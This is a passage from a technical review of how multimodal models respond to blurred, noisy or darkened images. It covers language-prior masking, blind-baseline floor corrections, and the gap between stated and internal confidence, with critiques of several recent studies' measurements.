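The experiment also doesn't test the banana example directly. With an image but no passage, the formula (with a weight of 1) fits any answer, because e_V is defined as the difference between the model's preference with and without the image. The experiment didn't vary the priors independently either. Qwen3.5-4B gave its prior only 53% to 66% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so it relied on the prior too little rather than too much. A direct test may be difficult, since Xie and Alanwar built a Bayesian benchmark from the models' own priors and it failed a check on objects with no typical colour.

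### The balance depends on the task

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, also degraded images and text separately, but found that the effect on a model's preference between the two differed by task. In their arithmetic test, the image showed one written problem and the text gave another, so the two supported different answers. In the other test, they paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a conflicting answer to the same question. They added increasing blur and noise to the images, and deleted or replaced up to 35% of the characters in the text.

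The table shows how far the median preference moved towards the clean source, in nats per token of the answer, when the other source was heavily degraded. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level questions.

| Model | Arithmetic, image degraded | Arithmetic, text degraded | Charts, image degraded | Charts, text degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
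| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

On arithmetic, degrading the text had a clearly larger effect than degrading the image in five of the six models, and the two effects were almost equal in the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On charts, degrading the image had the larger effect in all six. Two closed models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, were also affected more by degraded images on charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna was affected more by degraded text on arithmetic.

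Ghosh and colleagues checked whether the charts had been damaged more severely than the reports. They measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had only the degraded source, and compared the change in preference with that loss. The chart result held in all six models. It also held when they replaced the charts with pictures of tables containing the same numbers, so the bars and axes were not the cause.

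The formula from Barua and colleagues may explain the values near zero in the table. If a model gets little evidence from the picture of an arithmetic problem even when the picture is clean, blur has little to take away. Several of the models did favour the text before any damage. However, the tasks differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation. For example, the arithmetic sources contain two separate problems, while the chart and report answer the same question.

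Neither experiment demonstrates compensation in the strict sense, because the two sources disagree by design and the researchers don't treat either answer as correct. The experiments do show that models can shift their reliance towards a more legible source, which compensation would require. A user with one blurred photograph usually has no passage to supply with it, so the model can use only the rest of the image and its prior, which doesn't become more accurate as the image gets worse.

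### When clear evidence loses to the prior

If a model is shown a sharp photograph of a blue banana and answers "yellow", weak visual evidence can't explain the error. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied such errors in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their colour test used 493 clean images of objects in unusual colours. They argue that the models encode the colour in the image but still answer with the colour the object usually has.

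They measured the encoding by giving each model images of the blue banana and an ordinary yellow one, then calculating the distance between the resulting vectors inside the language model. If the model had failed to encode the unusual colour, the distance should have been smaller when it favoured "yellow". But on average, the distance when the model favoured the true colour was only 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance when it favoured the typical one. Linear probes also identified the colour about equally well in both groups.

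The team then compared the scores that the two answers received in the last layer. Across seven models, the gap between those scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with how often the model favoured the true colour, compared with 0.20 for the encoding distance. But the higher correlation is nearly a restatement of the result, because the team counted a success when the true colour had the higher score in the last layer. Models with larger average gaps in its favour will therefore tend to have more successes.

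It's also unclear how many of the answers counted as failures were actually wrong. By the last-layer measure, InternVL2-8B favoured the true colour in 58% of the images. In a later experiment on 293 of the same images, its accuracy was 83.6% before any intervention. A random sample is very unlikely to produce a difference that large, so the last-layer measure probably counted many correct answers as failures. That would make the two groups more alike and could hide a real difference in encoding.

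Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also used activation patching. They replaced the vectors from the blue banana image with those from the yellow one at a chosen layer, which changed 60% to 84% of the outputs from the true colour to the typical one. Replacing only the image tokens had almost the same effect in most models, while replacing only the text tokens did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the answers depend on the image tokens. The result doesn't explain the original errors, because the replacement gives the model new evidence for yellow instead of changing how it uses the evidence for blue.

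A more direct test pushed the vectors in the direction that separates unusual colours from typical ones. At the best layer for each of three models, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. InternVL2-8B improved the most, from 83.6% to 87.4%, so most of its errors remained. The intervention worked best in early layers and had almost no effect in the later layers where the true colour first overtook the typical one. If the only problem were a poor decision in those later layers, one might expect the intervention to help more there.

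The results still count against the idea that these models can't see the unusual colour, but they don't carry over to blurred photographs, where the evidence is weaker. If a probe can usually tell blue bananas from yellow ones, some evidence survives, but it may not be strong enough to outweigh the prior. Researchers could test this by blurring the unusual objects in steps, using a calibrated probe to estimate the strength of the evidence at each step, and checking whether the model changes its answer at the point where Bayes' rule says it should. If it switched to "yellow" at a much lower level of blur, the language model would be giving its prior too much weight. None of the studies described here has run this experiment.

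### A claim from deliberately altered images

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, make a stronger claim for the language model, but their evidence is weak. They altered 200 photographs to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the caption "A coconut." and argue that all the images mislead the encoder to a similar extent, while the language model determines whether the attack succeeds. They tested adversarial perturbations on a single model, so the result may not apply to ordinary blur or noise. Their evidence is also correlational, because they couldn't get activation patching to work.

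The paper's figures don't support the part of its claim that the language model amplifies the false signal in images where the attack works. In those images, the attack moved "coconut" up the vocabulary ranking by 5,724 places at the connector's output, but by only 3,754 places in the last layer of the language model. In the images that resisted the attack, it moved the word up 3,619 places at the connector's output and down 1,580 places in the last layer, so by this measure the language model weakened the false signal in both groups.

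Another measurement by Arokiaraj and colleagues is harder to believe. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th out of 152,064 vocabulary entries for all 200 photographs, both before and after the attack. They call this an architectural constant, but more likely the measurement didn't depend on the image, perhaps because of an error in the code.

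## When plausible guesses hide the loss

When a multimodal model's image tokens no longer show how many cyclists are in a photograph, the model may still give a plausible number from its language prior. This is masking, because the user can't tell from the answer that the visual evidence was lost. A single correct answer could come from either masking or compensation, so researchers have to compare answers over many questions.

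One test is whether the model scores higher on degraded images than its blind baseline, the score it reaches with a missing or blank image. A sharper test uses questions that the model would get wrong by guessing from the prior, such as the colour of a blue banana. But a model that reasons soundly from weak evidence can fail both tests, as with the blurred banana, so researchers also need to check whether its confidence falls as the damage gets worse.

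### What a model can answer without the picture

The gray-picture swaps by Bhutani and colleagues also provide a blind baseline, which is the share of a model's correct clean-image answers that stayed correct after the researchers swapped in the gray picture's tokens at the first layer of the language model.

| Model | MMBench (four options) | GQA (two options) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36% | 56% |
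| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3% | 4% |
| Idefics3-8B | 20% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 16% | 46% |

Qwen3.5-9B kept 81% of its correct answers on GQA, so only about a fifth of them depended on the image. Five of the other models kept 45% to 60%, roughly what guessing between two options would preserve. Most of their floor on GQA may therefore come from the question format rather than knowledge about the world.

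To pass a four-option question on MMBench, a model has to be right on more than half of its reordered versions, so independent random guesses on four versions would pass about 5% of the time. If the same rule applies to the gray-picture scores, the six models that kept 16% to 36% must often have recognised the likely answer from its wording. They may also have had a little information from the real image, because the question had already passed through one layer with it.

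Gemma 4 scored 4% on GQA, far below what guessing should give. The gray tokens probably disrupted its output, so its low scores are poor evidence that it has a weak prior.

### Correcting for the floor

Bhutani and colleagues subtract this floor when they measure how far into the language model an answer still depends on the image. The same correction works for degraded images. Let r be the share of correct clean-image answers that stay correct on the degraded image, and g the share that stay correct with the gray picture. The share of image-dependent answers that survive is then

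(r − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on sharp photographs, and 810 of those 900 correctly when the photographs are blurred.

| | Correct on sharp | Still correct with gray picture | Still correct on blurred | Image-dependent answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 630 | 810 | (0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 67% |
| Model B | 900 | 180 | 810 | (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 87.5% |

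Blur removed 90 of Model A's 270 correct answers that depended on the image, and 90 of Model B's 720. Both models appear to lose a tenth of their correct answers because the totals also include answers that didn't depend on the image.

The correction assumes that every answer the model can guess from a gray picture also stays right on a blurred one. But blur can mislead a model. If it made 30 of Model A's 630 guessable answers wrong, then 210 of the 270 image-dependent answers, or 78%, must have stayed right. Researchers can avoid the assumption by comparing the answers question by question, although the model could still get some of the 270 right by luck.

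When applied to overall accuracy instead of individual answers, the formula becomes (degraded − blind) / (clean − blind). This equals one minus the relative corruption error that Saxena and colleagues used to compare model sizes.

### Severe damage and what accuracy hides

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, began by randomly deleting image tokens after the encoder had produced them. They tested the models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in an image. Removing 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%.

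Guessing from the question can't explain this, because accuracy on POPE falls to about 50% when the image is missing. The encoder's attention has already spread information among the tokens, so a random quarter of them can still contain most of what is needed to answer a simple question. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also damaged the pixels. They either blacked out three-quarters of each image or blended the image with random noise, in a mixture of 25% image and 75% noise. The blind baseline was an entirely black image. The table averages their results over seven models.

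| Benchmark | Undamaged | Three-quarters black | Heavy noise | No image | Benefit kept, black | Benefit kept, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96% | 78% | 67% | 51% | 61% | 35% |
| A-OKVQA | 85% | 68% | 68% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| MME | 85% | 73% | 76% | 53% | 65% | 72% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls disproportionately little for such severe damage. This result is less striking after the floor correction, which is applied in the last two columns. On POPE, heavy noise removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having an image. Accuracy also need not fall in proportion to the area covered, because the relevant object may lie in the quarter that remains visible.

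POPE's design hides part of the loss. Half its questions ask about objects that aren't in the image, and a model with no evidence tends to answer "no", which is correct for that half. One version of the test also offered "unknown" as an answer, but LLaVA-1.5 never chose it. In that version, heavy noise lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 53% on present objects but only from 96% to 94% on absent ones, so overall accuracy fell from 94% to 74%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would reveal most of the hidden loss.

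Models can also guess when they write freely. Lan and colleagues asked models to describe images from AMBER, a benchmark that checks which objects a description mentions. With no image, 64.3% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained at least one invented object, compared with 31.7% for undamaged images. Heavy noise barely changed that rate (31.4%), though the descriptions covered slightly less of what the images showed. InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B, however, mentioned no objects without an image.

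### When the usual answer is wrong

Lan and colleagues tested whether a model notices that an expected object is missing. They used an image generator to replace the object in 117 POPE photographs with something unrelated, but kept the question the same. For example, the right answer to a question about a baseball glove became "no" once the glove had been replaced.

| Model | Answers "yes" after the object is replaced |
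|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% |

These errors don't come from the question alone. When given a black image, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" to every POPE question, so its "yes" when asked about the missing glove must come from something in the photograph, presumably the player and the field. Merlo and colleagues found similar guesses based on the scene.

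Such guesses fall between compensation and masking. A blind baseline misses them completely because a black picture removes the setting too. The floor correction therefore counts them as benefit from the image, so its results overstate how well the models can still see the object.

Lan and colleagues also painted over the object in black without replacing it. The models still answered "yes" for 67% to 94% of POPE images when the paint followed the object's outline, and for 44% to 84% when it filled a rectangle around the object. The higher figures are partly justified, because a glove-shaped black patch is evidence of a glove. All these edited photographs were otherwise sharp. Replacing the object and then blurring the whole image would show how much more often models rely on the setting as the object becomes harder to see.

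### Charts, geometry and a suspicious row

Accuracy sometimes rises when images get worse. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that degrading the images raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, by an average of 1.08 points. The paper also broke down two other models' MathVista scores by question type.

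| Type of question | Phi-3-Vision, undamaged | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Phi-3.5-Vision, undamaged | Motion blur | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts and other figures | 57.6% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 48.7% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| Word problems | 31.2% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 33.9% | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Textbook questions | 54.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 55.7% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| General visual questions | 36.9% | 33.0% | 34.6% | 43.6% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
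| Geometry problems | 41.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.0% |

This section omits the fog results because they are almost certainly wrong. Both models' fog scores match their scores on undamaged images to the last decimal place in all 13 MathVista columns and on MMMU, a test of university subjects. Either Xing and colleagues copied the wrong row or the software never applied the fog. They also report that Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly zero on ScienceQA's image questions after every attempt to restore the damaged pictures, which looks like another software failure. The blur scores are more credible because they follow a similar pattern across two kinds of blur and two related models.

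Motion blur roughly halved Phi-3-Vision's accuracy on figures but did not lower its accuracy on geometry. The average over all types, which fell from 45.2% to 32.5%, hides this difference. Reading a chart depends on small labels and thin lines, which blur destroys. The lines of a geometry diagram may survive blur, or the text of the problem may give the model enough to answer without the diagram. A blind baseline, in which the model answers without seeing the image, would help to decide between these explanations, but Xing and colleagues do not report one for these questions.

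A blind baseline would also help explain the small gain for LLaVA-1.5. Xing and colleagues suggest that damage makes the model concentrate its attention on the important parts of the image, and they did find more concentrated attention when they tested it on ScienceQA. But LLaVA-1.5 answered only 23.3% of the MathVista questions correctly before the images were damaged. If many of those answers were guesses, any disturbance could turn some wrong guesses into right ones by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 61.6% and lost 4.1 to 8.7 points under noise, blur and snow. On the text-reading questions of TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 lost accuracy under every kind of damage.

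### How the probabilities change

A model's answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this with BENCH-C, a test with 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 kinds of image damage and five levels of severity. They chose questions on which three small models' answers changed with severity, so the results don't show how often such changes happen in general.

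For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the options before and after the damage. Let p be the probability of the option it chose. The mismatch between confidence and correctness is

C = 1 − p if the answer is right, and C = p if it is wrong

They also measured how evenly the probabilities were spread, using entropy S scaled to run from 0 to 1. Writing Δ for the change caused by damage and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, their robustness score is

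−ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

The middle term adds a penalty when a model's mismatch grows while its probabilities become more concentrated, for example when it assigns more probability to a wrong answer. The last term reduces the credit for an improvement when the probabilities also become more evenly spread.

Sui and colleagues report that mild damage can raise accuracy while making these scores worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, damage might correct five wrong answers and spoil three right ones, raising accuracy by two points, while lowering the model's confidence in the answers that stayed right. But such gains are exceptions. Averaged over all the damage, each of the 13 models lost 4.0 to 11.5 points of accuracy.

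The score also has a flaw for detecting masking. A model should become less confident when blur weakens the evidence, but the score counts this as a failure. If the model's confidence in a right answer falls from 0.7 to 0.4, for example, its score is −0.3. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the model has become less reliable.

The separate results for right and wrong answers are more useful.

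| Answer before and after damage | Share of cases | Average change in C |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 39.9% | +0.019 |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8% | −0.516 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 |

From these figures one can work out how confident the models were in their new errors. Take a case where damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. If p₁ is the model's confidence in the right answer before the damage and p₂ its confidence in the wrong answer afterwards, then

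ΔC = p₂ − (1 − p₁) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

On average this equals 0.679, so p₁ and p₂ must add up to 1.679. Since p₁ can't exceed 1, the average confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 0.679. Average confidence fell by only 0.006 where answers were wrong both before and after the damage, and by 0.019 where they were right both times. These probabilities come from 13 different models and don't measure calibrated confidence, but damage did little to lower the models' confidence.

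Damage corrected an error in 4.8% of cases, but it did not necessarily help the model see. A wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, so any change in its correctness counts as an improvement. Sui and colleagues also interpret these corrections as instability.

### Stated and internal confidence

A user normally sees only the confidence that a model states in words. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared it with internal confidence, the average probability the model gave to each token of its answer as it wrote it:

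internal confidence = (1 / T) Σ p(yₜ)

where the answer has T tokens and p(yₜ) is the probability of the token at position t, given the image, the question and the tokens before it.

The test used 100 food photographs, with four possible names for each dish. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways at three severities and gave them to two models with about 2 billion parameters each. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

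| Images | Errors per 100 | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong resampling | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model stated nearly the same confidence every time, with averages between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its internal confidence was a much better guide under most kinds of damage, which suggests that the model had information about its reliability that wasn't reflected in its stated confidence.

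Ferdous highlights the result on undamaged photographs, but it depends on a single error. The rows with 7 to 13 errors are stronger evidence, and internal confidence still did much better in those. The food photographs may also make the task unusually favourable. Piórczyński and colleagues found confidence a much weaker guide for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about real-world scenes, even with clean images. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) describes a well-documented problem with medical images, where models give confident wrong answers and no internal signal distinguishes them from correct ones.

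Both confidence measures failed under severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below what guessing would give, while its stated confidence fell by 0.029 and its internal confidence by 0.057. The accuracy of the other model, SmolVLM, fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence scored only 0.54 at separating right answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM rarely stated a confidence, and when Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs, he got a usable figure only once.

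Rescaling the stated confidence didn't solve the problem either. The confidence was almost constant, so no rescaling could make it useful as a warning. The correction Ferdous fitted on undamaged images widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

Larger models may do better. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) found that they were consistently better at quantifying their uncertainty, though it didn't focus on degraded images. Size hasn't eliminated overconfidence in the closed models tested so far. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, De Jong and Valdenegro-Toro) studied the stated confidence of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on corrupted images. According to Ferdous, these older models remained overconfident as the damage increased, and their confidence matched their accuracy better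 when they declined to answer more often.

### Whether a confident guess is the language model's fault

Suppose a photograph is so dark that its pixels no longer show which of four dishes is on the plate. The language model isn't at fault for naming the wrong dish, but stating 87% confidence in that answer is a separate error. With four equally likely options and no evidence, the right confidence is 25%, which a model can work out without seeing the food.

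One defence of the language model is that its training and testing reward guessing. Ferdous's test required a choice between four dishes. Cheng and Li's (2026) study of driving scenes, *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, is stricter and counts a non-committal answer to a safety question as a failure. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models cope better with ambiguous inputs but still often hallucinate because they follow instructions too strictly.

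Scoring by accuracy can heavily penalize a model for caution. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B answered POPE questions under heavy noise. When it had to answer yes or no, it got 60% right and 40% wrong. When it could also answer "unknown", it did so for 81% of the questions, and got 15% right and about 4% wrong. Its accuracy was much lower with the "unknown" option, although it made about a tenth as many errors.

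If a right answer earns 1 point, an "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the forced answers score 60 − 40c per 100 questions and the cautious ones 15 − 4c. The cautious answers score higher once c exceeds 1.25. For a driver or a doctor, a confident error could easily warrant a larger penalty than that.

The defence has limits, because most of the models rarely chose "unknown" even though it was an option. Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of the noisy images, but the other five models did so for at most 16%, and LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B never did. When the picture was entirely black, only one model still chose it. That is easier to excuse, since "no" is an accurate answer to whether a black picture shows a glove.

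The encoder could also be responsible for the confidence. If it turns a dark photograph of noodles into features that closely resemble those of a clear photograph of cake, even an ideal language model would confidently answer "cake". But Zhang's probes could usually detect from an encoder's features that part of an image had been blurred. If features contain similar signs of darkness, the language model could use them to lower its confidence. Not doing so would be a utilisation failure, even when the features no longer show what the dish is.

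*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* gives another reason to judge the answer and the confidence separately. It argues that a stated confidence is a kind of testimony whose value depends on what the model perceived. A witness who saw almost nothing might reasonably offer a best guess if pressed, but shouldn't sound as certain as after a clear view. Qwen2-VL-2B fails that standard, whether the vision encoder or the language model lost the information about the dish.

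Asking the same questions with a blank picture would help locate the cause of Qwen2-VL-2B's overconfidence. If its stated confidence stayed at about 87%, the overconfidence couldn't depend on features that resemble the wrong dish, and the language model or its training would be the likely source. If its confidence dropped sharply, misleading features from the dark photographs would be a more plausible explanation. Ferdous's 19 conditions don't include a blank picture. They also don't include brightened versions of the dark photographs, which could show whether the evidence was gone or the models had only failed to use it.
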